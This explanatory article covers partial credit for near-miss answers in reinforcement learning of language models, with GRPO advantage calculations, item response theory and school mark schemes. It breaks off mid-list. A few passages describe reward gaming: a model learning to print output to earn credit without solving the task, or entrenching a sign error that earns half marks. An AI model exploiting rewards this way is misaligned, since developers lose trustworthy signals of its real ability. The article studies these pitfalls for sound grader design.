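# Partial credit for near-miss answers when grading AI outputs for training

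## What is partial credit, and how does a score change a model?

Partial credit is a score between the one a wrong answer gets and the one a fully correct answer gets. Teachers give it when a pupil sets up a problem properly but makes an arithmetic mistake. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training at issue here, a language model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program then changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Partial credit for a near miss may therefore help the model learn to answer correctly, or it may teach the model to keep producing near misses.

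The equation 2x² − 5x − 3 = 0 has roots 3 and −1/2. A model using the quadratic formula might correctly find that the number under the root sign is 49, but then write −5 where the formula needs +5. It would compute (−5 ± 7)/4 instead of (5 ± 7)/4 and report −3 and 1/2. A program that compares only final answers gives this attempt zero, the same score it gives a reply of "17" or a blank page.

A near miss is an answer that fails the full standard but comes close to it by some stated measure. The grader is whatever turns an answer into a score, and it may be a program, a set of software tests, a person or another model. A grader gives partial credit if it can give a near miss a score between those for a wrong answer and a right one. The alternative is all-or-nothing grading, which many papers call binary reward, where a fully correct answer gets full score and any other answer gets zero.

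The measure of closeness needs stating because people use "almost right" for at least four different things:

- A good method with a slip in it, like the sign error above.
- A result that lies close to the right one, as a number or as a piece of text. Someone who answers 2.8 and −0.4 is within 0.2 of both roots.
- Some parts done and others not. A solver who reports only the root 3 has half of the solution, and a program that passes nine of its ten tests is in a similar position.
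- A right result from bad reasoning. A solver who makes the sign error and then a second one that cancels it will report 3 and −1/2.

The same answer can be close by one of these measures and far by another. Measured by method, −3 and 1/2 is one symbol away from a correct solution. It is also very close as text, since "−3, 1/2" and "3, −1/2" differ only in the position of the minus sign. On the number line it is much further off, because −3 is 2.5 away from the nearest true root, and someone guessing without doing any algebra could easily get closer.

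A correct answer reached through bad reasoning counts as a near miss only if the grading standard covers the reasoning. A grader that reads only the last line gives it full marks. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who want to train a model with their own grader, warns that lucky guesses make the training signal too noisy. It recommends rewriting tasks to make guessing harder, for instance by turning a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one.

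### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time assigning a probability to every possible next token. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers, and researchers call it the policy when they train it with scores. One round of training has four steps.

1. Sample. The training program takes one prompt and draws several answers from the policy. Each is a rollout.
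2. Score. The grader assigns each rollout a number, the reward.
3. Compare. The program works out how far each reward lies above or below the average for that prompt. This is the rollout's advantage.
4. Adjust. The program changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

The program then moves on to other prompts and repeats the cycle, often for thousands of problems.

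A widely used recipe for the comparison step is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical problems. The method it modified needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that second model and uses the average of the group instead:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

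The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, so it is large when the scores in a group differ a lot and zero when they are all the same. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither step changes the advantage. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question. Their model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

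In the simplest version of GRPO, with a single reward for each answer, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. If the sign-slip solution comes out above average, training makes its correct square root more likely and its wrong sign more likely too. Only other rollouts can separate the two. The correct square root also appears in correct solutions, which get a push of their own, whereas the wrong sign does not. (Shao and colleagues also tried a version that scores each reasoning step, a process reward.)

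### Three groups of eight

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a near miss 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, and the program samples eight rollouts for the quadratic. The table gives the advantages, calculated with the formula, for three possible groups, both with the half mark and with all-or-nothing grading.

| Group of eight | Rollout | Advantage if a near miss scores 0.5 | Advantage if a near miss scores 0 |
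|---|---|---|---|
| 2 near misses, 6 wrong | near miss | +1.73 | 0 |
| | wrong | −0.58 | 0 |
| 1 correct, 3 near misses, 4 wrong | correct | +1.98 | +2.65 |
| | near miss | +0.54 | −0.38 |
| | wrong | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| 6 correct, 2 near misses | correct | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| | near miss | −1.73 | −1.73 |

If a group contains two near misses and six wrong answers, all-or-nothing grading gives all eight a score of zero. The standard deviation is then zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to training. With half marks for the near misses, the rewards add up to 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217. Each near miss gets 0.375/0.217, or +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.125/0.217, or −0.58. Training therefore moves the model towards the quadratic formula and away from whatever the other six attempts were doing. It also moves the model towards the sign error, because the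 group contains no correct rollout that would count against it.

Groups without a signal are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts comes out all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, a group of eight will be all wrong about 66% of the time. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, and found that 44% of prompts would give no signal at a group size of eight. Partial credit can't give all of those groups a signal, because in some every answer is correct, and an all-wrong group gains a signal only if some of its answers are closer to correct than others.

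The half mark in the first group could have been any other positive number. With a near miss worth 0.1, the mean falls to 0.025 and the standard deviation to 0.043, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves the general statement: the GRPO advantages in a group stay the same if one multiplies all its rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them. It also proves that the average squared advantage is exactly 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal. So a group whose best answer has a sign error in it produces advantages as large, on this average, as a group containing correct solutions. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven here instead of eight. That shrinks every advantage by about 6% and changes nothing else.)

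Setting the credit for near misses very low, at 0.05 say, does not limit the harm it can do in a group with no correct answers, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports the same cancellation with a different kind of small reward. Wang trained models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and added a bonus for predicting what the model would observe next. In groups where every attempt at the chore failed, the bonus was the main thing left for the formula to compare. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three runs collapsed, ending with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%, and the size of the advantages showed no trend across the tenfold range. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the model did about as well as one trained without the bonus. The cancellation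 also applies to near-miss credit, but the collapse may not, because a prediction bonus is easier to exploit. A model can earn it by staying where nothing changes.

Once a group contains correct answers as well as wrong ones, the size of the mark starts to count. Take the group with one correct answer, three near misses and four wrong. At 0.5 the near misses get +0.54. At 0.1 they get −0.20, and training pushes them down. At 0.9 they get +0.94, while the correct answer gets only +1.16, so the model has little reason to prefer a right answer to a sign slip. The crossover comes at exactly 0.2, and a line of algebra explains why. A near miss gets a positive advantage when its mark exceeds the group mean. With c correct answers and w wrong ones in the group, that works out to

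mark > c / (c + w)

The right-hand side is the share of correct answers among the rollouts that are not near misses, which is one in five for this group. With a mark of 0.5, near misses gain as long as the group has more wrong answers than correct ones.

The third group has six correct answers, two near misses and no wrong answers, so any mark below 1 is below the group's average. The near misses get −1.73, the same as under all-or-nothing grading, because when a group has only two different scores, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of just two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so 1 against 0.9 has the same effect as 1 against 0.

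So the same mark can encourage or discourage an answer, depending on how often the model solves the problem. A sign slip given half marks gets +1.73 when the model cannot yet solve the equation, +0.54 when it occasionally can, and −1.73 when it usually does. This helps with partial credit, because training encourages near misses at first and discourages them as correct answers become common, without anyone having to change the mark. But the shift happens only if the model starts producing correct answers.

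Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick describe one such variant, Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group mean. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also skip the division, and their reward includes partial credit. A model judges each requirement of a writing or instruction task as met, partly met or unmet, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively. They compare two groups of three answers, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in the first and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages, about −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the second group is close to a tie. Weng and colleagues instead subtract the mean and multiply by a fixed 6. In a side experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model improved faster and reached a higher peak when trained without the division.

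Under their rule, the size of a score matters even in a group with no correct answers. Two near misses among six wrong answers get +2.25 each if a near miss scores 0.5, and +0.45 if it scores 0.1. A developer who wants partial credit to have only a small effect can therefore give near misses a low score. The crossover stays in the same place because both methods subtract the same mean, so whether a near miss gains or loses still depends on the other answers in its group.

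### What developers choose

OpenAI's companion guide, *Graders*, calls partial credit "sometimes helpful", and its design tips recommend a smooth score over pass/fail because gradual changes in the score help training identify which changes matter. Its sample instructions for a model acting as grader award 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for an answer somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 for anything else. In another example, the model must extract a name and an email address, each worth half the score. The name can earn credit for close spelling, but the email address must match exactly.

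OpenAI's fine-tuning guide gives a fuller example. The model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. The label is worth half the score and must match exactly. A second model scores the explanation as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. One question asks whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy does not mention it, so the right label is "needs review". An explanation that simply asserts the data is encrypted in transit gets 0.5 in the sample marking scheme, as partially correct but unconfirmed. With the wrong label "yes", that answer would total 0.25. It is a near miss because half of its claim, the part about stored data, is true. But it also gives an assurance about security that the policy does not support, and training would make it more likely in a group where most answers do worse.

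According to the same guide, a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve through this kind of training. The first group in the table shows how much this depends on what counts as success. A model that never solves the quadratic gets the minimum score on every attempt under all-or-nothing grading, but some of those attempts score higher if the grader recognizes a sign error.

OpenAI is withdrawing the service that these guides describe. According to its *Deprecations*, the platform for evaluations and its graders was due to shut down on November 30, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. The guides are still useful as a record of what one leading laboratory recommended to people outside it.

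Several open projects give no partial credit, particularly for code. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a model for competitive programming that earns +1 if its program passes every test for a problem and −1 if it fails any of them, either by giving a wrong output or by exceeding the time or memory limit. Problems have hundreds of tests on average, and a program that fails one test gets the same −1 as a program that fails them all. Nous Research used the GRPO advantage with groups of eight. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, because the formula cancels it. The best-performing setup discarded groups in which every program passed or every program failed, even if all eight failing programs nearly worked.

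The model's first-try accuracy on the LiveCodeBench test rose from 60.79% to 67.87%, so all-or-nothing grading can work when the starting model already solves more than half of the problems. Nous Research compared three training objectives but used the same reward for each, so the result doesn't show whether partial credit would have done better or worse. The training problems came from DeepCoder, an earlier open project. The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports that DeepCoder also rewarded only programs that passed all their tests.

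*SecureCodeRL* (2026) takes the opposite position on the same kind of task. It gives credit for steps short of passing tests because many failing programs crashed or printed nothing. A program with valid syntax scores 0.2, one that also runs without an error scores 0.4, and one that also prints any output scores 0.6. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that runs, prints one irrelevant word and passes no tests therefore scores 0.6, more than half the score of a perfect solution.

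## What does scoring in steps reveal that right-or-wrong scoring hides?

All-or-nothing grading gives two failed programs the same score, even if one was closer to working. Psychometricians, who study tests statistically, can calculate how much evidence a grader loses this way by using item response theory (IRT). IRT is a family of models that link a test-taker's ability to the chance of each score on each item (a single question or task). It was developed for human exams and questionnaires, but the formulas use only scores, so they also apply to a language model's scored answers.

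### The Rasch model and discrimination

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. It covers items that a grader marks right or wrong:

P(right) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty share one scale, which analysts usually set so that test-takers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

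The Rasch model lets items differ only in difficulty, but real items also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model accounts for this by multiplying θ − b, ability minus difficulty, by a discrimination parameter, a. Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, plots items with discriminations of 0.5 and 2.5, among others. When the discrimination is 0.5, someone one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time and someone one unit below it succeeds 38% of the time. When it is 2.5, the figures are 92% and 8%.

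Both models assume that a single ability underlies all the items and that, among test-takers of the same ability, doing well on one item makes doing well on another no more or less likely. In *The Elements of Item Response Theory*, Favia, Comins and Thorpe (2012) surveyed 403 students about false beliefs, such as the idea that the Sun is at the center of the Milky Way. They sorted their 12 statements about galaxies into three sets before comparing difficulties, because items can be placed on one difficulty scale only if they draw on much the same knowledge.

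### Models for ordered scores

Suppose a teacher marks the quadratic from the previous section out of 2. An attempt with no usable method gets 0, the right method with a sign slip gets 1, and both correct roots get 2. Each score now needs its own probability curve, and the three probabilities must add up to 1 at every ability level. The main models all build these curves from right-or-wrong curves like Rasch's, but they define a "step" from one score to the next differently.

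In the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, a step means reaching a given score or a better one:

P(k or better) = exp(a(θ − b_k)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b_k)))

P(exactly k) = P(k or better) − P(k + 1 or better)

The threshold b_k is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of scoring at least k. Thresholds must rise with the score, because nobody can be more likely to score at least 2 than at least 1. With thresholds of −1 and 1 and a discrimination of 1, a test-taker of ability 0 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 1 and a 27% chance of scoring 2, which leaves 46% for a score of exactly 1. All the steps of an item share one discrimination, which can differ between items. Favia and colleagues used this model because their scores had a natural order: 1 for a student who had dropped the false belief before college, 2 for one who rejected it because of the course,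 and 3 for one who still held it.

Geoff Masters's partial credit model of 1982 compares only neighboring scores. Among people who get either k − 1 or k, the share who get k follows a Rasch curve with threshold b_k. The threshold is therefore the ability at which the two scores are equally likely. For an item marked 0, 1 or 2, some algebra gives

P(0) = 1 / D

P(1) = exp(θ − b_1) / D

P(2) = exp((θ − b_1) + (θ − b_2)) / D

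where D is the sum of the three numerators. The same thresholds of −1 and 1 now give a solver of ability 0 a 58% chance of the middle score instead of 46%, so a threshold from one model can't go straight into the other.

Quan and Wang (2025) point out in *Collapsing or Not* that scoring in steps assumes whoever earns a score of k has also met the requirements for k − 1. This assumption matters for near misses, but it doesn't mean the later step is harder. The arithmetic may be easy once a solver has chosen the right formula.

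Masters's model has no discrimination parameter. Eiji Muraki's generalized partial credit model of 1992 puts one back, multiplying each bracket in the formulas by *a*. This lets it fit items that differ in how sharply they separate stronger test-takers from weaker ones, but it needs more data. According to Penfield, researchers have obtained stable estimates for Masters's version from about 300 test-takers, and with fewer than about 400 the models without a discrimination parameter are probably the safer choice.

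Some tasks have steps that a solver must complete in order. The sequential Rasch model, from 1990, gives each step its own chance of success among solvers who passed the previous one. In one of Penfield's exercises, a test-taker has a 70% chance of passing the first step and, after passing it, a 40% chance of passing the second. The scores 0, 1 and 2 then have probabilities of 30%, 42% (0.7 × 0.6) and 28% (0.7 × 0.4).

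### Is one wrong answer better than another?

All of these models take the order of the scores as given. Someone has decided beforehand that a sign slip is better than no method at all. R. Darrell Bock's nominal response model of 1972 drops that assumption, so an analyst can use it to find out whether one wrong answer goes with more ability than another. Each possible answer k gets two numbers:

P(answer k) = exp(c_k + a_k θ) / (the sum of the same expression over all answers)

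The first number, c_k, sets how common the answer is among people of average ability, and the slope, a_k, sets how that changes as ability rises. Penfield gives an example with one correct answer, for which both numbers are 0, and three wrong ones. The first two wrong answers both have c equal to 0, with slopes of −1.5 and −2.0. Under this model, 66% of test-takers at ability −2 choose the second wrong answer and 24% choose the first. At ability 0, 30% choose each. At ability 1, 15% choose the first and 9% choose the second. Both become less common relative to the correct answer as ability rises, but the second declines faster, so someone who picks the first is probably more able than someone who picks the second.

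The third wrong answer also has a slope of −1.5, with c equal to −1. It is rarer than the first by the same factor at every ability level, so choosing one over the other gives no evidence about ability, even though the two may look very different to a grader.

Any measure of closeness can be tested this way. If answers that are close by that measure have no higher slope than other wrong answers, then people who get close are no more able than people who don't, and the measure is measuring something else. Edit distance in the quadratic example might well fail this test.

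The evidence from multiple-choice exams is discouraging, however. *Polytomous* models, which allow more than two outcomes, often seem to gain precision over right-or-wrong scoring by distinguishing among wrong answers. *Multiple-Choice Tests* (2014) found this pattern in a real data set, then showed in two simulation studies that it was largely an artifact of the models. A more elaborate relative of Bock's model did beat right-or-wrong scoring, but only when the popularity of a wrong answer rose and then fell as ability increased, instead of simply falling. Real exams rarely have such answers. The finding may not carry over to open-ended work, where wrong answers come from errors such as sign slips rather than from test writers inventing tempting options.

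### Calculating what a middle score is worth

In IRT, information measures how precisely a score estimates ability. An item is informative at a given ability level if the probabilities of its possible scores change quickly around that level, relative to the random variation in the scores. Information adds up over independent items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to select the most useful criteria for judging language models.

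For right-or-wrong scoring, information equals

(slope of P)² / (P × (1 − P))

where P is the chance of a right answer and the slope is how fast it rises with ability. For the partial credit model the formula is even simpler, because information equals the variance of the score. *Information Functions of the Generalized Partial Credit Model*, a report from the Educational Testing Service, adapted the calculation to Muraki's model for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of US pupils, and Donoghue (1994), in *An Empirical Examination of the IRT Information of Polytomously Scored Reading Items*, took it to NAEP's reading questions.

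For example, an item marked 0, 1 or 2 under the partial credit model might have thresholds of −1 and 1. At ability 0, the numerators for the three scores are 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(1 − 1) = 1. They add up to 4.72, so the probabilities of scoring 0, 1 and 2 are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The average score is 1, and the variance is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42.

If the grader instead records only whether the answer got full marks, the chance of full marks at ability 0 is 0.212, and the slope of that chance is also 0.212. The information is 0.212² / (0.212 × 0.788), or 0.27. The table repeats the calculation for other abilities.

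| Ability | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Information, scored 0/1/2 | Information, full marks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The middle score helps most with solvers who are far from full marks. At ability −1, ten such items scored in steps are as precise as about 28 items that count only full marks. At ability 1 they are as precise as 12, and at ability 2 as precise as 11. A strong solver who misses full marks has nearly always earned the middle score of 1, so reporting only "not full marks" loses very little information.

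A grader could get much of this benefit more simply by keeping two scores but counting any answer worth at least 1 as a pass. Because this item is symmetrical, doing so reverses the column for full marks, giving 0.31 at ability −1 and 0.13 at ability 1. For a group of uniformly weak solvers, 0.31 is most of the 0.37 available. Scoring in steps is worth the extra effort when the solvers vary a lot in ability, or when one solver is going to improve a lot.

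### When almost nobody gets the middle score

If the thresholds are swapped, so that the first is 1 and the second is −1, the first step is the harder one. A solver of average ability who scores above zero then usually gets full marks. The quadratic would show this pattern if almost everyone who knew the formula also got the sign right.

The middle score, 1, is more likely than 0 only when ability is above the first threshold, at 1, and more likely than 2 only when ability is below the second, at −1. No ability meets both conditions, so the middle score is never the most likely one. Its probability peaks at 16%, at ability 0, where scores of 0 and 2 each have a probability of 42%. Even if the two thresholds were equal, the middle score's probability would never exceed one third.

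Scoring in steps also adds much less information when the thresholds are swapped. At ability −1, scoring the original item in steps gave 175% more information than counting only full marks. With the thresholds swapped, it gave 28% more (0.43 versus 0.34).

Psychometricians have argued for years about what such "disordered" thresholds mean. David Andrich, who derived a form of the partial credit model in 1978, regards them as a sign that the scoring has failed. His example is a course graded fail, pass, credit or distinction. Taken literally, disordered thresholds could mean that a student on the border between pass and credit is more able than one on the border between credit and distinction, which is absurd. More broadly, Andrich argues that the data should be able to contradict the order of the categories. *Investigating the Functioning of Rating Scales With Rasch Models* likewise treats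 thresholds as an empirical test of whether the categories of a rating scale reflect rising levels of whatever it measures.

Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, reply that if the data fit the model, the scores are in order even when the thresholds are not. Disordered thresholds reflect how many people fall into each category. This is useful to know if one has a view on how many there should be, but the disorder isn't necessarily a fault.

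Linacre (1999) gives an example in *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)*. About 100 people work in a building, and someone counts them every ten minutes, recording "fewer than 100", "exactly 100" or "more than 100". "Exactly 100" belongs between the other two categories, but it rarely occurs, so the thresholds are disordered.

Linacre also altered real records in which staff had rated patients' functioning on seven levels. In one version he swapped the labels of levels 1 and 2, so that the higher number stood for the worse patients. The thresholds stayed in order, but the error showed in the average ability of the patients at each level, which fell from −1.97 at the supposed level 1 to −2.18 at level 2. In another version he kept the correct labels but deleted half of the 88 ratings at level 2. This put the first two thresholds out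 of order, moving them from −2.22 and −1.70 to −1.49 and −2.33, although the meaning of each level had not changed.

That seems to me decisive on the narrow question.

Threshold order is a poor check on whether scores are in the right order. It is better to compare the average ability of the people who get each score. For example, a grader can check whether half marks go to better attempts than zeros do by comparing how the solvers in each group do on other problems. Disordered thresholds are still a useful warning that the middle score covers a narrow band. Winsteps' *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, a help page for Rasch software, says they are not a statistical problem but that one may want wider categories in practice.

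Andrich has a stronger case on a related point. Swapping the thresholds doubled the item's information at ability 0, from 0.42 to 0.84. Linacre (2006), in *Item Discrimination and Rasch-Andrich Thresholds*, counted this as a possible advantage, for instance in tests that only have to separate passes from fails. Andrich (2006), in *Item Discrimination and Rasch-Andrich Thresholds Revisited*, answered that the gain can be an illusion.

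Andrich's example adds four right-or-wrong items of equal difficulty into one score from 0 to 4. If the answers are independent, a test-taker whose ability matches the difficulty has about a 6% chance of scoring 0 and the same chance of scoring 4, and the thresholds run in order from −1.39 to 1.39. Andrich then made the other three answers depend on the first. Someone who got the first item right had an 88% chance of getting each of the others right, and someone who got it wrong had a 12% chance. The chances of scoring 0 and 4 rose to 34% each, the chance of scoring 2 fell from 38% to 4%, and the thresholds became disordered.

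Under the partial credit model, the variance of the total would count as information. That variance is 1.0 for the independent items and 3.0 for the dependent ones, but the dependent items provide less evidence because three of the answers largely repeat the first. If they repeated it completely, the four items would provide only as much evidence as one.

This often happens when graders give partial credit for parts of an answer. A teacher might give one mark for each root of the quadratic. Andrich's method gives thresholds of −0.69 and 0.69 for two independent parts of equal difficulty. But the roots are far from independent, because anyone who has written (5 ± 7)/4 can read off both. Their thresholds would therefore be closer together or in reverse order. The second mark would then add little to the first, even though the mark scheme appears to reward two achievements.

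### Comparisons on real tests

*Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* (Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys, 1978) compared right-or-wrong scoring with two methods that credit partial knowledge, one based on probabilities and the other on rankings. The experimenters controlled how much people knew by giving them partial information about the answers, which told the experimenters what the true scores should be. Both partial-credit methods were more reliable than right-or-wrong scoring, and a second experiment with vocabulary questions had the same result.

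Extra score levels don't help if people don't use them. *Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* compared seven-point and two-way scoring for a questionnaire on how favorably people present themselves. Most answers fell at 1–2 or 6–7, and some of the categories in between were never the most likely response at any level of the trait. Two-way scoring gave a better statistical model fit and better item properties. The questionnaire measures personality rather than skill, but two-way scoring would probably have similar advantages for a grader whose half marks are equally rare.

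Items that allow partial credit also usually take longer to answer. Pearson and Garavaglia's review of the evidence for NAEP, in NCES's *NAEP Validity Studies* (2003), cites an analysis by Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer of the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American pupils take for college credit. In that analysis, sixteen multiple-choice questions gave twice as much information as one written-answer question that took the same time, and cost much less to mark. The comparison is between two kinds of question, not two ways of marking the same answer. If a solver has already written a long answer, marking it in steps recovers evidence that right-or-wrong marking would discard, but this doesn't show that long answers are the most efficient way to measure ability.

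Analysts often discard the middle scores afterwards. Quan and Wang cite a survey of three psychology journals from 1998 to 2000, in which 11.5% of articles had reduced a scale to two categories at least once, and only a fifth of those gave a reason. They simulated tests of 12 items scored from 0 to 4. On half of the items, few people earned one of the scores, so they merged it into an adjacent score. With data from the graded response model, merging caused no problems and slightly improved the estimates of ability. With data from the generalized partial credit model, the merged items no longer fitted the model and their estimated parameters were biased, though the usual test of fit didn't detect the problem in small samples.

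The difference comes from how the two models define a step. In Samejima's model, "at least 3" means the same thing whether or not the grader separates 3 from 4. In Muraki's model, each threshold is between two neighboring scores, and merging two scores removes a pair. So a developer who collects graded scores and later reduces them to pass or fail cannot assume the old difficulty estimates still hold.

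### When the score changes the test-taker

The effect shown in the information table also appears in training. Suppose a policy has ability −2 on the item with thresholds −1 and 1, and training samples eight rollouts. Each has a 1.3% chance of full marks. Under all-or-nothing grading, all eight fail about 90% of the time, and the group gives no signal because the scores are identical. If the grader also awards the middle score, all eight scores are identical only about 7% of the time.

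But the information gained from a middle score doesn't show how large that score should be. An analyst measuring ability only needs to tell three kinds of answer apart, and the labels A, B and C would work as well as numbers. In GRPO, however, the size of the middle score can determine whether near misses become more or less common.

IRT also assumes that the test-taker's ability stays fixed during the test. A half mark for a sign slip is evidence of a pupil's ability but doesn't change it. In reinforcement learning, the half mark changes the policy, and may do so without raising the ability it was evidence of. When printing output isn't rewarded, it is probably a sign of a better program. Once a reward like *SecureCodeRL*'s gives credit for it, a model can learn to write programs that print something and do nothing else.

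If training has taught a model to make the sign slip every time, it will get half marks on each of 20 items like the one in the table. That is an average of 1 per item, so the partial credit model estimates its ability as 0. A solver with that ability would get full marks on about four of the 20, but the trained model gets none. An analyst could notice this pattern, since a solver of ability 0 would get 20 half marks only about once in 60,000 attempts. GRPO has no such check. A group of eight sign slips gives no training signal, so the model keeps making them.

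## How do teachers and examiners decide what a near miss is worth?

Item response theory starts from scores that somebody has already given. In schools, examiners give them by following a mark scheme, which lists what earns marks in each question. Mark schemes for mathematics are the most useful for a case like the sign slip, because they give marks for each part of a solution.

### Method, accuracy and follow-through

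AQA (2024), one of the boards that set the GCSE exams taken by pupils in England at about 16, divides its mathematics marks into types:

- Method marks (M) are for a correct method that could lead to the right answer.
- Accuracy marks (A) are for results that follow from a correct method.
- Independent marks (B) do not depend on the method.
- Follow-through marks (ft) are for correct working after an earlier mistake.
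- Special-case marks (SC) are for a common misinterpretation that still has some mathematical value.

Follow-through marks stop a student from losing marks twice for one slip. After the sign slip, both roots will be wrong even if the rest of the work is correct. The examiner therefore works out the roots from the student's own expression and gives the mark if the student's answers match them.

Mark schemes do not always give credit for correct work that follows from an error. Marking guidance for AQA's *Level 2 Certificate in Further Mathematics* (2024) includes a question worth two method marks and one accuracy mark. One student writes 16d − 5 = 15d − 35 and correctly solves it to get −30. With a 6 in place of the 5, the student would have reached the right answer, −29. The examiner gives one mark out of three, for the side of the equation that is right. The student loses the second method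 mark because the equation is wrong, and the accuracy mark because the scheme does not allow follow-through for it.

Another student writes only −29, with no working, and gets all three marks, because AQA's examiners take a right answer as evidence of the method. They would give no marks if the question had asked for a proof or told students to show their working. Scottish examiners following the instructions of SQA (2018), then the country's exam board, give no marks for a correct answer without working unless the marking scheme makes an exception for that question.

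SQA also limits follow-through. Examiners must keep marking after an error, but they award marks for the later work only if it is about as hard as the model solution. If a student miscopies a quadratic equation and the result is no longer a quadratic, SQA tells examiners to withhold the next mark. Otherwise students could earn marks for solving an easier problem than the one set.

### The sign slip under three designs

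Examiners often use a levels-based scheme for long written answers, because a list of points can't cover all the ways an essay can be good. They match the whole answer to one of several levels, each with its own description of quality, then choose a mark within that level.

Teachers also use rubrics, which list criteria and usually describe several levels of quality for each. HEQCO (2020), an Ontario agency for research on higher education, distinguishes analytic rubrics, where the grader scores each criterion separately, from holistic rubrics, where the grader makes one overall judgment. HEQCO recommends analytic rubrics for identifying an individual student's strengths and weaknesses, and describes holistic rubrics as cheaper and easier for large-scale assessments.

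The table applies these designs to the solver who wrote (−5 ± 7)/4 and reported −3 and 1/2. The points scheme and the analytic rubric are invented for the example. The holistic scale comes from *A New Assessment Model in Mechanics of Materials* (Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald, 2019), which describes its use in an engineering course at Michigan State University. The scale gives 100% for a correct and fully explained solution, 80% for a wrong answer caused by one or two minor errors, and 0 for a wrong answer caused by a conceptual error.

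| Design | What the grader gives marks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Points, with follow-through | Using the formula (1 of 1), finding 49 (1 of 1), writing (5 ± 7)/4 (0 of 1), working out both roots from the solver's own expression (1 of 1) | 75% |
| Points, without follow-through | The same, except that the roots must be right (0 of 1) | 50% |
| Analytic rubric | Choice of method (4 of 4), accuracy of working (3 of 4), checking the answer (0 of 4) | 58% |
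| Holistic scale | The whole solution: a sound process with one minor error | 80% |

A third of the marks in the analytic rubric are for checking, and this solver evidently didn't check, since putting −3 into the equation gives 30 instead of 0. A teacher who cared less about checking would drop that criterion, and the same work would then score 88%.

All of these scores are well above 0.2, the break-even point in the earlier group with one correct answer. Training with any of them would make the sign slip more common in that group.

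The 80% is the least certain of the four scores. Averill and colleagues count an error as minor if it is an algebraic, computational or similar human mistake and the solution would have been correct without it. The sign slip fits that definition, but a grader might decide that the solver doesn't know the formula begins with −b, which would make the error conceptual and the score 0. The solver's written work may not show whether the error was a slip or a misunderstanding.

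### When one part has to be right

A grader who has scored several criteria needs a rule for combining them. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes three:

- Compensatory: the grader adds up the scores, usually with weights, so strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another.
- Conjunctive: the work must reach a minimum on every criterion.
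- Disjunctive: reaching a minimum on one criterion is enough.

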